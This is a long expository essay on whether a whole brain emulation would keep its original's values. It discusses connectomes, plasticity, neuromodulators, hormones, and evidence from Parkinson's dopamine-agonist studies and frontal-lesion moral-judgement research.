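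Real circuits behave somewhat like the toy one. In *Reliable neuromodulation from circuits with variable underlying structure*, Rachel Grashow, Ted Brookings and Eve Marder (2009) joined pairs of living crab neurons through computer-controlled artificial synapses. They varied the strength of the synapses and of one ion current, then added serotonin or a drug that acts on acetylcholine receptors. On average, each chemical made the circuits burst faster, but it made some circuits burst more slowly.

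In *Circuit Robustness to Temperature Perturbation Is Altered by Neuromodulators* (2018), Sara Haddad and Eve Marder warmed the stomach circuits of crabs until their rhythms broke down. Two modulators made the rhythm more robust to heat, and serotonin made it less so. Robustness also differed considerably between animals, which Haddad and Marder attribute to hidden differences in cell and network parameters. Heat affects every channel in a circuit at once, as a surge of a neuromodulator can, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a large change of state in an upload, even though an upload's neurons wouldn't overheat.

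These experiments suggest that a fitted upload could match her original while chatting in a quiet room but respond differently when frightened, in love or exhausted, because neuromodulators would act on underlying parameters that differ from the original's. The evidence comes from small circuits that drive muscles, and most of Grashow's circuits responded in the usual direction. It is better evidence that such an upload would feel too much or too little than that her feelings would reverse.

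### How far a connectome and recordings fix the answer

A connectome should rule out many of the wrong settings, since a model can't use a connection that isn't there. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how many it rules out. They simulated a "teacher" network, which stood for the real brain, and a "student" network with the same connections. The student lacked the teacher's settings for individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to its input, and had to learn them by training.

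When they trained the student only to perform the teacher's task, it often succeeded with different internal activity, so the connectome and the task together were not enough to determine that activity. When they trained it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it could also predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons. The number of recordings needed depended mainly on how many independent patterns the network's activity contained, which can be far smaller than the number of neurons. Without the connectome, recordings from a subset did not determine the activity of the other neurons in this way.

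This is encouraging for emulation, because nobody could record every neuron in a large brain. But the student had exactly the right connections and used the same kind of equations as the teacher, advantages that a real project would lack. Even the best fly map leaves out more than half of the detected synapses. A model can also match the recorded activity without recovering every parameter. If the activity barely depends on some parameter, training does little to correct errors in it, and a neuromodulator that was absent during the recording could later make that parameter important.

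Obtaining the recordings is a bigger obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording a whole human brain cell by cell will probably remain infeasible for physical and ethical reasons.

### Frozen synapses and update rules

So far the neurons have only been firing. A brain also changes as it runs, and djbinder separates these changes by how long they take:

| Process | Timescale | What changes |
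|---|---|---|
| Firing | Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes |
| Short-term plasticity | Tenths of a second to seconds | How strongly a synapse responds to repeated use |
| Long-term plasticity | Minutes to hours | The lasting strength of a synapse |
| Structural plasticity | Days to weeks | Which synapses exist |

The slower processes depend on more complicated chemistry, and scientists understand them less well. The more detailed human model in Zanichelli and colleagues' report includes firing and short-term plasticity but leaves out the slower changes, so each synapse keeps the lasting strength it had when the model started.

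A frozen model might react just as the original would to a joke or an insult, and djbinder guesses that its behaviour would stay plausible for seconds or minutes. After that it would diverge from the original, because only the original's synapses would have started to change. If an upload's brother apologised for an old quarrel, she might be moved, but she would retain nothing of the apology once her attention shifted. Her existing values would be safe in one sense, since a frozen model can't learn new ones and restarting it would always bring back the same person, but she couldn't keep a promise for long because she would forget making it.

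Freezing also removes a way for the brain to repair itself. Neurons adjust their own sensitivity to keep their activity within a workable range, so a living circuit that has lost some excitation can partly compensate. A model with accurate rules for this adjustment might correct some of the damage from a poor scan. But the rules would only push the circuit back towards normal activity, and because of degeneracy, many different circuits can have normal activity. The repaired circuit might work well and still respond to dopamine differently from the original.

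Adding learning to a model creates a new risk, because the learning rules may be slightly wrong. Suppose, for example, that experience adds 2 units a day to the strength of a synapse and that 10% of its strength decays each day. The synapse settles at 20, where the daily gain equals the daily loss. If an emulation starts from a perfect scan but uses a decay rate of 8%, its synapse will start at 20, rise to about 23.4 after two weeks and eventually settle at 25.

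In this example, the decay eventually stops the drift. Without such a restoring force, the same small excess could keep accumulating until the synapse hit some limit. So whether wrong update rules would give an upload a modest, stable bias or a steadily growing one depends on details of the rules that nobody has fully measured.

The rules by which synapses change are hard to measure because microscopes detailed enough to show individual synapses destroy the tissue. Researchers can see a synapse before it changes or after, but not both. djbinder suggests growing many similar neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and killing different ones at different times to piece together the sequence. A million such measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 to $10 billion. It is unclear which number is closer to what a project would need, because nobody has yet tried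 to learn the full update rules for even one type of neuron. Neurons in a dish may also behave differently from neurons in a brain.

Simulating the molecules inside each synapse is another option, but it is slow. djbinder cites a benchmark in which simulating ten seconds of activity in one signalling pathway in one dendritic spine took about 2,400 processor core-hours. Learning takes minutes to hours and involves many pathways.

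### Would wrong update rules act like a drug?

djbinder argues that an upload with slightly wrong update rules would probably remain coherent but come to differ from the original much as someone does after long exposure to a drug. She would be recognisably the same person, with altered learning, emotional regulation and personality. The argument rests on a contrast. Small chemical changes, such as those from antidepressants, sedatives or a variant of a single gene, can affect emotion, memory or thinking. Yet people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Djbinder concludes that firing is fairly robust, while the rules for change are delicate.

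Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The gene is COMT, whose protein helps break down dopamine, and Linssen and Koene also cite it as an influence on working memory. But *Meta-analysis of the cognitive effects of the catechol-O-methyltransferase gene Val158/108Met polymorphism* (Jennifer Barnett and colleagues, 2008) pooled many studies and found little if any association between the variant and cognitive performance. Antidepressants and sedatives do have effects, but they alter how neurons signal as well as how synapses change, so they can't show that the update rules in particular are delicate.

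The evidence that firing is robust also has a gap, because the neurons that remain after someone loses brain tissue still follow the right equations. An emulation with a wrong firing equation would be more like a brain under a general anaesthetic, which alters signalling throughout the brain and can abolish consciousness. Firing may therefore be as sensitive to systematic errors as learning is. But a serious error in firing would show at once, while an error in learning might take weeks to appear. This delay supports djbinder's concern about update rules, though for a different reason.

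The comparison with drugs may also understate the risk. Doctors prescribe a drug for years only if most people can live reasonably well on it, but mistakes in equations aren't selected this way. djbinder accepts that wrong rules could push an emulation into states that no biological brain can reach, with unpredictable results. The drug comparison is reasonable for small errors in the rules but is little help in predicting the effects of large ones.

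### Filling gaps by training

If builders can't measure part of the brain, such as the update rules, they could use machine learning to find a substitute that works. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, another LessWrong essay, apparently by the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, argues that this would make the emulation less human. The essay is mainly about the danger that partial emulations would speed up AI research.

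One argument starts from the claim that a missing part could work in many ways, only a few of them human. Builders can easily measure whether an upload solves problems or remembers a list, but they have no comparable measure of whether it does so the way a human would. Training would therefore tend to produce useful substitutes, which would make the upload more capable but not much more like the original person. Benson-Tilsen imagines an upload that is just like a human over 30 seconds but slowly diverges as it learns by non-human rules.

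The toy circuit has the same problem. Training it to output 6 can produce any a and b whose product is 6, including pairs that no human brain would contain. Similarly, the student networks in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's study learned the task without reproducing the teacher's activity. Training on a person's speech and behaviour would help, but Benson-Tilsen points to language models as evidence that a system can imitate people fairly well without working as they do.

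Training for performance does sometimes reproduce the activity of real neurons. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen et al., 2024) describes a network built from the wiring of 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. The researchers trained its unknown parameters to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings of neurons. The network's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The team trained 50 versions, which did not all detect motion in the same way, but the best performers also tended to match the real cells most closely.

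The method probably worked because detecting motion is a large part of what those cells evolved to do, and because the wiring left few good ways to do it. There is no obvious equivalent for a person's values, since nobody can write down a task whose best solution is, for example, one woman's particular affection for her sister.

The stronger reply to Benson-Tilsen is that builders can fit the missing parts to recordings of brain activity instead of to performance. Recordings constrain the network's internal activity as well as its output. In Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's simulations, this added constraint often made the student network do the task the way the teacher did, rather than merely do it. In the toy circuit, this would be like measuring a directly, which leaves only one value of b that gives 6.

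Nobody can record a whole human brain in this way, so Zanichelli and colleagues propose an indirect route. Researchers would first collect detailed scans and recordings from small animals such as worms and young zebrafish. They would use these to train a model to predict a neuron's or synapse's behavior from its shape and molecules, then apply the model to scans of larger brains. Some evidence suggests this can work. Simone Holler and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, recorded from connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same synapses with an electron microscope and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger.

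Benson-Tilsen objects that this recovers only one electrical property, and that changes in a neuron's shape and gene activity over minutes to days would be much harder to infer. The rules may also differ between species. *Allometric rules for mammalian cortical layer 5 neuron biophysics* (Beaulieu-Laroche et al., 2021) compared one type of cortical neuron in ten mammals. In nine of them, the density of certain ion channels rose predictably with neuron size. Human neurons had far fewer of these channels than their size predicted. A model trained on the other nine species would therefore have given human neurons of this type too many channels.

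Researchers can correct errors of that kind by recording from living slices of human brain tissue removed during surgery. These recordings are less useful for modeling learning, because a slice usually survives for only hours or days, cut off from the rest of the brain and from most of its usual neuromodulators. They offer little evidence about how the same synapses would have changed over a month of ordinary life. An upload fitted to them could closely match the original person's reactions and still learn by the wrong rules.

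## What does a wiring diagram omit about motivation and emotion?

A connectome records only synapses, but many of the signals that make a person hungry, frightened or fond of someone reach neurons through the fluid between cells or through the blood.

### How a neuromodulator works

Neurons store their signalling molecules in tiny bubbles called vesicles. At an ordinary synapse, vesicles empty into a narrow gap, and the molecules open ion channels on the far side within about a millisecond. Neurons that use neuropeptides, and many that use dopamine or serotonin, also release them away from synapses. These molecules drift through the surrounding fluid. They can travel micrometres and act on neurons that have no synapse with the neuron that released them, as Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues explain in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023).

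A drifting neuromodulator affects only cells with a matching receptor. Most of these receptors act on ion channels indirectly. When dopamine binds to one, the receptor starts a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell that changes how easily the cell's ion channels open. D1-type dopamine receptors raise the level of a messenger called cyclic AMP and D2-type receptors lower it, so one release of dopamine can make some neurons easier to excite and their neighbours harder to excite. The change lasts until the dopamine has gone and the cell has reversed the reactions, which takes anywhere from seconds to hours.

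A simple formula shows what this can do to a neuron's firing rate r:

r = g(I − θ) when the input I is above the threshold θ, and r = 0 otherwise

The gain, g, sets how steeply firing rises with input. A modulator can change either θ or g.

| State of the neuron | Firing rate for an input of 12 | Firing rate for an input of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| No modulator (θ = 10, g = 1) | 2 | 5 |
| Lower threshold (θ = 8, g = 1) | 4 | 7 |
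| Higher gain (θ = 10, g = 2) | 4 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold adds 2 to both rates, so the difference between them stays at 3. Doubling the gain raises both rates and widens the difference to 6. If the weaker input came from seeing an acquaintance and the stronger one from seeing a close friend, higher gain would increase how much more the neuron fires for the friend, even though no synapse had changed.

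### One wiring diagram, several behaviours

The stomach circuit of the Jonah crab has 26 neurons, 22 of which take part in one or both of two rhythms. The fast rhythm, with a cycle of about a second, filters chewed food and moves it along. The slow rhythm, with a cycle of 10 to 20 seconds, runs intermittently and drives the teeth inside the stomach.

In *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* (2025), Fickling, Cook and colleagues removed this circuit from crabs and bathed it for 15 minutes in a neuropeptide that can start the chewing rhythm. In salt water, a low dose started the rhythm only occasionally. The same dose worked more often in blood from a crab that had not eaten for at least a day, and more often still in blood from a crab that had eaten an hour earlier. Replacing salt water with the unfed crab's blood had about the same effect as raising the dose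 tenfold. The team found no peptide of the same family in either kind of blood, so other, unidentified hormones probably made the circuit more responsive, a change that a map of its synapses would not show.

In *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012), Eve Marder concludes from work of this kind that the connectome provides only a minimal structure, and that neuromodulators determine which working circuits it forms. Cornelia Bargmann reaches a similar view in her review *Beyond the connectome* (2012), which covers studies of worms, flies and the retina as well as crustaceans.

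One of the worm's circuits affects a behavior somewhat like sociability. A sensory neuron called ADL detects a chemical that other worms release. Its chemical synapses make the worm avoid the chemical, while its electrical synapses with a neuron called RMG promote gathering with other worms. A neuropeptide receptor in RMG, called NPR-1, can suppress the electrical route. Mario de Bono and Bargmann (1998) found that a difference of one amino acid in this receptor can determine whether worms feed alone or in groups. The worms gather partly to escape high oxygen, so the likeness to human sociability is loose. Still, a model with the right connections but the wrong version of NPR-1 would feed in groups when the original worm fed alone, or the reverse.

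### Signals that the worm's anatomy does not predict

Researchers chose those circuits partly because modulators have strong effects there. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) instead surveyed most of the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons fire when exposed to light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds, they stimulated one neuron and recorded the others. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the other's activity.

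The team then ran the same experiment on a computer model built from the connectome. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but across all pairs the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time. Adjusting the strength and sign of every synapse to fit the recordings improved the match, but it was still poor.

Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms to test whether signals outside synapses explained part of the mismatch. The mutants lack a protein that neurons need to release dense-core vesicles, which carry neuropeptides and modulators such as dopamine. Fewer pairs of neurons responded than in normal worms, and the responses matched the anatomy somewhat better. In 53 pairs, the signal appeared in normal worms but not in mutants, which suggests that it travelled entirely outside synapses. Most of these signals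 were about as fast as the rest, so neuropeptides can do more than slowly change an animal's overall mood.

The engineered worms were sluggish, and the team held them still during recording. Peptides also spread across a worm's head far more easily than they would across a human brain. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* poses a more direct challenge. It describes a model that uses only the connectome's links but learns their strengths from recordings of this kind. The model's predictions for worms left out of its training matched the recorded responses 92% as well as the recordings matched one another. Scrambling the connectome made the predictions much worse, and adding links beyond the connectome did not improve them.

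This is good evidence that wiring matters a great deal, but peptides may still be important. Training gives each synapse whatever strength best fits the recordings, so the strengths of nearby synapses can include a peptide's effect. That should work while the worm's chemistry stays much the same. A harder test would be to train the model on well-fed worms and see whether it predicts recordings from hungry ones. An upload would have to remain accurate through similar chemical changes every day.

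### A second network, made of peptides

A microscope can't show which neurons a peptide reaches, so Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues inferred it. They treated one neuron as linked to another if the first makes a peptide that the second has a receptor for, and both have fibres in the same bundle or, in a looser version, the same region of the body. They took the matches from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 possible peptide and receptor combinations, keeping 92 pairs of genes whose products interact at low concentrations.

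Even the stricter version of the worm's peptide network contains 34% of all possible links between neurons, compared with 2.5% for chemical synapses. Only about 5% of neuron pairs linked by peptides also share a synapse. Two neurons called CAN have no chemical synapses, so a model built only from these synapses could drop them without apparent loss. Yet killing them kills the worm, and peptides link them strongly to the rest of the nervous system. The best-connected neurons in the peptide network include AVK and PVT, which earlier work had tied to arousal and sleep-like states.

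These are possible links, and many may rarely carry a signal. But Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues also had to leave out receptors whose peptides are unknown, so the true network may be denser. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) had already mapped signaling by the monoamines, the family that includes dopamine and serotonin. That network is star-shaped, with a few neurons signaling to many others. An error in emulating one of those few neurons would be systematic because it would affect many cells at once.

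The worm *C. elegans* has roughly as many genes for peptide receptors as a human does, so the human peptide signalling network is unlikely to be simpler than the worm's. Yet the worm simulations in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) include no signalling outside synapses.

### Adding molecules to the map

Newer scanning methods record some molecules along with the wiring. In one called PRISM, described in 2025, researchers at E11 Bio used viruses to give neurons in living mice random combinations of marker proteins, which act as a barcode for each cell. They then expanded a block of hippocampus and stained and imaged it in repeated rounds, which provided 23 channels for barcodes and synaptic proteins. Repeated staining avoids the shortage of colours that limited Tavakoli and colleagues, and further rounds could in principle detect dopamine or serotonin receptors. However, the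 block was only about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and the barcodes must be added while the brain is alive.

A cheaper method is to identify each cell's type from its shape and look up which receptor genes that type normally uses. This would usually give the emulation the right kinds of receptor, but in amounts typical of the cell type rather than the amounts in the original person's brain.

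Even with complete labels, the strength of each effect would remain uncertain. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, distinguishes a connectome, which shows which neurons can affect each other, from an "effectome", which shows how strongly they do. Working out an effectome requires disturbing neurons and observing what happens. Marder recalls in *Understanding Brains* that nine possible circuits for three types of lobster neuron fit the recordings she and Judith Eisen had made. They had to inactivate neurons with light to find out which circuit was real.

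### What the main modulators contribute

How much such gaps would change an upload's values depends on what neuromodulators do, and researchers disagree about the role of each major one.

Dopamine is the best studied. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997), in *A neural substrate of prediction and reward*, proposed that dopamine neurons signal how much better or worse things turn out than expected:

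δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the reward the brain expects from a situation onwards, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts future rewards. Suppose a woman expects a party to be worth 4 and it turns out to be worth 6, with no further reward to come. Then δ is 2, and her brain raises its estimate of how rewarding parties are.

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that dopamine mainly produces wanting, which they distinguish from liking. In 1998 they reported on rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the striatum, a brain region that helps select actions. The rats would not eat unless someone fed them, yet their faces showed the usual signs of pleasure when they tasted sugar.

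If dopamine mainly supports learning, an emulation with a dopamine fault would start with the original person's tastes and gradually lose them through experience. If dopamine mainly drives wanting, the emulation's motives would be different from the start. There is good evidence for both roles, so builders should expect both kinds of change.

The brain's own opioids contribute more to liking. Susana Peciña and Berridge (2005) injected an opioid-like drug into the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, in rats. In one spot of about a cubic millimetre, the drug increased the facial signs of pleasure. Over a much wider area, it made the rats eat more without increasing those signs. A scan could be highly accurate overall and still have a serious fault in a spot this small. Opioids also affect attachment. Anna Moles and colleagues (2004) found that mouse pups without the main opioid receptor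 cried less than usual when separated from their mothers.

Oxytocin is more popularly associated with love, but the evidence for its role has become less clear. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, and drugs that block their oxytocin receptors interfere with this. Yet when Kristen Berendzen and colleagues (2023) bred voles without working oxytocin receptors, the voles still formed pairs. Perhaps oxytocin was never essential, or perhaps other systems compensated as the voles grew up. If they compensated, a scanning fault that disabled the receptors could still disrupt attachment, because it would, like the drugs and unlike the gene deletion, affect a brain that had already developed with working receptors.

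Serotonin may affect patience as well as mood. Kayoko Miyazaki and colleagues (2014) found that mice waited longer for delayed food when researchers used light to activate their serotonin neurons. Whether low serotonin causes depression is disputed. Joanna Moncrieff and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research and found no consistent evidence that it does, though critics replied that the available measurements of serotonin are too indirect to rule it out. If serotonin affects patience more than mood, an upload with too little serotonin signalling might be no sadder than the original but quicker to give up on projects and friendships that take a long time to develop.

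Noradrenaline reaches most of the brain from a small cluster of cells in the brainstem, and it helps strengthen memories of frightening events. Gary Aston-Jones and Jonathan Cohen (2005) think it adjusts gain, which is how strongly neurons respond to their input. Moderate levels with short bursts keep an animal on its task, while steadily high levels make it distractible and ready to try something else. Angela Yu and Dayan (2005) think noradrenaline signals a surprise large enough to suggest that the old rules no longer apply. Too much noradrenaline might therefore make an upload jumpy, or too willing to abandon settled beliefs.

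### Where social motives come from

Neuromodulators change the strength of a motive, but something must first determine what the motive is for. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about neuroscience, explains this by dividing the brain into two parts. In his account, the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, which make up about 96% of the brain's volume, start with almost no knowledge and learn within a lifetime. Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, specified by the genome, supply rewards and other signals that steer this learning. For example, a baby has to learn what a fridge is, but not that hunger is bad.

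Social motives are harder to explain this way. A person can feel glad that a friend on another continent has found work, but her genes cannot contain a circuit for that friend or for employment. *Neuroscience of human social instincts: a sketch* (Byrnes, 2024) suggests that the brainstem has crude innate detectors for things like faces and voices. Their output trains a predictor in the learning part of the brain, and the predictor eventually responds whenever she thinks about a person, even an absent one. The hypothalamus can then combine the signal that she is thinking about someone with a signal that the thought comes with pleasure or distress. If it produces reward when she imagines someone she likes being happy, she will learn to want her friends to be happy.

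On this account, an adult's love for her sister is mostly stored in learned connections, which a good scan of the cortex and striatum might capture. The drives that formed that love and keep renewing it come from small, peptide-rich clusters of cells deep in the brain. These clusters may be harder to emulate than cortex. If the drives were wrong, the upload could start with the right attachments and then slowly learn different ones.

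Animal experiments give the general idea some support. Zheng Wu and colleagues (2014) identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that contain a peptide called galanin. Killing these cells made mice care for pups much less, and activating them in males that normally attack pups made the males groom the pups instead. Ding Liu and colleagues (2025) found two connected groups of hypothalamic neurons, one active while a mouse is isolated and one active when it rejoins others.

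Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion (2017) conflicts with a strong version of Byrnes's view. She argues that emotions such as fear have no dedicated circuit and that the brain assembles them from bodily sensations, past experience and learned concepts. If she is right, faults in the cortex could alter emotions more directly than Byrnes expects. Other critics doubt that the cortex begins as blank as Byrnes suggests, because genes shape its areas and long-range connections before birth. Byrnes's circuit for caring about friends is also a hypothesis, and the mouse studies show innate control of parenting and seeking company, but not of gratitude or guilt. The concern about uploads depends only on the weaker claim that deep brain structures help maintain social motives in adults. The mouse evidence makes that plausible for people, though it can't show how much of an established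 friendship would survive if those structures were emulated incorrectly.

### What the body adds

A brain scan also leaves out the organs that help set the brain's moods. Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, argue that an upload would still need a simulated or robotic body because the brain has no clean boundary between controlling a body and higher thought. Planning and judgement depend on regions that also handle sensing and movement, and even abstract ideas draw on physical experience, as when people speak of prices "going up".

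They expect the connection between brain and body to be fairly easy to build, because the signals in nerves to muscles and sense organs are comparatively simple. But they describe the brain as perceiving only through these nerve signals, which is too narrow because the blood also affects the brain. In Fickling's crabs, a change in the blood alone altered how a circuit responded. In people, the hormones ghrelin and leptin carry signals about hunger and fat stores to the hypothalamus, and cortisol, oestrogen and testosterone act on receptors in many parts of the brain. A brain scan does not record how these hormones rose and fell over days and months in the original person. With a standard simulated body, the upload's appetite and stress response would differ from the original's. Blood tests taken over some months of the original's life could supply much of the missing information.

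A racing heart can cause anxiety as well as result from it. Brian Hsueh and colleagues (2023) fitted mice with a light-driven pacemaker and raised their heart rates in bursts. The mice became more cautious in risky, exposed places but not in safe ones. Suppressing activity in the posterior insula, a region of cortex that monitors the body, reduced the effect. An upload whose simulated heart never sped up might therefore feel less afraid in situations that would have frightened the original, and take more risks.

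Leaving out signals from the body might change the person only slightly. Injuries high in the spinal cord cut off much of the nerve traffic from the body, yet most people with them still report strong emotions. But these people still have their hormones and the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart and gut without passing through the spinal cord, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen if all of these signals were missing.

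### From a wrong receptor density to a changed preference

Suppose that the builders of an emulation cannot measure the original's D2 dopamine receptors, and the standard value they use is 30% too high for her. In the striatum, neurons with D1 receptors tend to promote actions, and neurons with D2 receptors tend to hold them back. Dopamine quietens the second group, so extra D2 receptors make it quieter still. Anne Collins and Michael Frank (2014) model the two groups as weighing the benefits and costs of an action. In a simplified version of their model,

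value = benefit − w × cost

where w falls as dopamine binds to more D2 receptors. The numbers below are invented, and they compare an evening with her sister (benefit 5, cost 2) with an evening at a casino (benefit 8, cost 7.5).

| Step | Original | Upload |
|---|---|---|
| D2 receptors | 100 | 130 |
| Receptors with dopamine bound (40%) | 40 | 52 |
| Weight on costs, w = 1 − bound/100 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
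| Value of the evening with her sister | 3.80 | 4.04 |
| Value of the casino | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Chance of choosing the casino | 35% | 67% |

The last row uses a common rule for noisy choices, in which the chance of choosing the casino is 1/(1 + e^(−2d)), where d is the casino's value minus the sister's.

The upload enjoys her sister's company as much as before, since that benefit is still 5, and she would truthfully say she loves her. She has only become less sensitive to costs, but because the casino has more of them, she now spends about two-thirds of these evenings gambling instead of a third. Over the following months, she would form gambling habits and perhaps make friends at the casino, and she and her sister would share fewer new experiences. By then her preference for the casino would be part of her learned connections, and correcting the receptor value might not remove it.

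The direction of the change is plausible. Kelly Zalocusky and colleagues (2016) found that activating neurons with D2 receptors in the nucleus accumbens during decisions made risk-seeking rats choose more safely. Some patients with Parkinson's disease also develop compulsive gambling while taking drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors.

A real fault could have a different effect, because dopamine neurons also have D2 receptors, which limit how much dopamine those neurons release. If the 30% excess applied to these receptors too, the upload would release less dopamine. If the share of D2 receptors bound then fell from 40% to about 31%, the number bound would return to roughly 40, and costs would regain their original weight. But the D1 receptors would also receive less dopamine, so benefits would count for less, and she might lose interest in both the casino and her sister.

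Builders could avoid this fault by scanning the original before death with positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer to estimate D2 receptor levels in the striatum. PET gives only an average over several cubic millimetres, but that is enough to detect a standard value that is 30% too high throughout the region. PET tracers exist for only some receptors, and there are few for the neuropeptide receptors on which many of the hypothalamus's circuits depend.

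## What do drugs, injuries and disease show about how values change?

Some real patients resemble the imaginary upload who took up gambling because she gave too little weight to downsides. People with Parkinson's disease lose the neurons that supply dopamine to the striatum, which makes them slow and stiff. Most take levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and many also take a dopamine agonist, a drug that activates dopamine receptors directly. Some people on an agonist start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, including people who never did so before. Doctors call these problems impulse control disorders.

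### Parkinson's drugs and compulsive behaviour

Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) interviewed 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease in the United States and Canada. They found at least one impulse control disorder in 17.1% of patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% of the others. Compulsive buying was the most common, followed by gambling. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders in patients with Parkinson disease* notes that a drug manufacturer supported the study, though a company that sells such drugs would have little reason to exaggerate their harm.

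A single interview misses disorders that start later or have already ended. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*. Of the 306 who had no disorder at the start, an estimated 51.5% of those who ever took an agonist developed one within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who never did. The margins of error are wide (42 to 62% and 5 to 30%). Higher agonist doses and longer use were each linked to more disorders, but levodopa was not strongly linked to them.

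Rates of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients vary from place to place. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder in the Luxembourg Parkinson Cohort*, found them in 15.4% of 253 patients on agonists and 6.9% of 217 patients not on agonists, close to Weintraub's figures. But Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients in Shanghai area*, found them in only 9 of 217 patients, or about 4%. Differences in doses, drugs and willingness to admit to the behaviour could all contribute to the variation.

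None of these studies assigned the drugs at random, so the patients who received agonists may have already been more prone to compulsions. Other evidence still suggests that the drugs contributed. On a questionnaire that also picks up mild cases, 18.5% of newly diagnosed, untreated patients reported some symptom of this kind, compared with 20.3% of healthy people, so the disease alone probably doesn't explain the compulsions. People who take agonists for restless legs can also develop them. In Corvol's patients, the disorders gradually resolved after the patients stopped taking the drug.

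The type of receptor also seems to matter. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Impulse control and related behavioral disorders (ICRD) in Idiopathic Parkinson's Disease*, found that patients in Hong Kong had a lower risk of these disorders on the agonist bromocriptine than on pramipexole or ropinirole. Pramipexole and ropinirole act unusually strongly on D3 receptors, which are concentrated in the ventral (lower) striatum, an area involved in reward. If that explains the difference, an emulation with the right total number of dopamine receptors but the wrong mix of types could have distorted motives.

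Agonists can change what patients learn from experience while leaving much of their thinking alone. Nikoletta Bódi and colleagues (2009) found that untreated patients learned poorly from gains and well from losses, and that agonists reversed this. The treated patients resembled the invented upload, which gives too little weight to downsides. When studies tested memory and self-control in patients with impulse control disorders, some found weaker working memory than in other patients and others found no difference.

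The change can be slow to appear. Bastiaens and colleagues (2013) followed 46 patients who were taking agonists and had no disorder at first. Eighteen developed one, half of them more than 23 months after starting the drug. Patients may also hide the behaviour or fail to see it as a problem, and their accounts often differ from their relatives'. A receptor fault in an upload could likewise go undetected in both a month of tests and a sincere interview.

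Too little dopamine stimulation causes the opposite problem. Stéphane Thobois and colleagues (2010) followed 63 patients who sharply cut their dopamine drugs after having a brain stimulator implanted. Within a year, 34 became apathetic, and about half of those recovered. The surgery and the disease may have contributed to the apathy, but the pattern fits the version of the casino example in which the upload lost interest in both gambling and her sister.

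Even so, more than four in five of Weintraub's agonist users had no disorder when he interviewed them. The risk is higher in people who are younger, seek novelty, or have a personal or family history of gambling or heavy drinking. Julia Kraemmer and colleagues (2016) estimated that common genetic differences accounted for 57% of the variation in who developed compulsive behaviour after starting treatment, though their sample was small for such an estimate. The drugs apparently cause this behaviour partly by strengthening existing tendencies. The same fault might therefore turn one upload into a gambler and leave another much as she was, so builders could not assume that a model that worked for one person was safe for the next.

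### Moral judgement after frontal damage

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes, helps produce emotional responses, especially social ones such as guilt. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six people with damage to this area on both sides, acquired as adults. Their IQs averaged 106 and ranged from 84 to 143. But a neuropsychologist who reviewed interviews and relatives' reports rated five of the six, including the patient with an IQ of 143, as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

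The six patients, 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage to other parts of the brain answered questions about 50 hypothetical situations. In 13 of these, saving more lives required a harm that provokes strong emotional aversion, such as smothering one's own baby to save a group of people. The patients approved of the harm more often than either comparison group in all 13. Their odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. If a healthy person would approve half the time, an odds ratio of 4.7 means a patient would approve about 82% of the time.

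Their judgement was otherwise normal. They answered like everyone else when the harm was less direct, and they unanimously rejected selfish acts such as abandoning a baby to avoid caring for it. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the usual moral rules. When two rules conflicted, healthy people felt a strong aversion to causing the harm themselves, while the patients decided by counting lives. An upload with a comparable fault might therefore pass a test of whether it knows moral rules.

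The experiment had only six patients, and their difference from healthy people only just reached statistical significance. All six already had marked emotional problems, so the experiment can't show how often such damage changes a person. But other groups have found much the same thing, and *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites two further lesion studies that agree. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome*, however, mentions studies in which people with brain injuries made ordinary choices in the dilemmas and differed only in giving less mature reasons for them.

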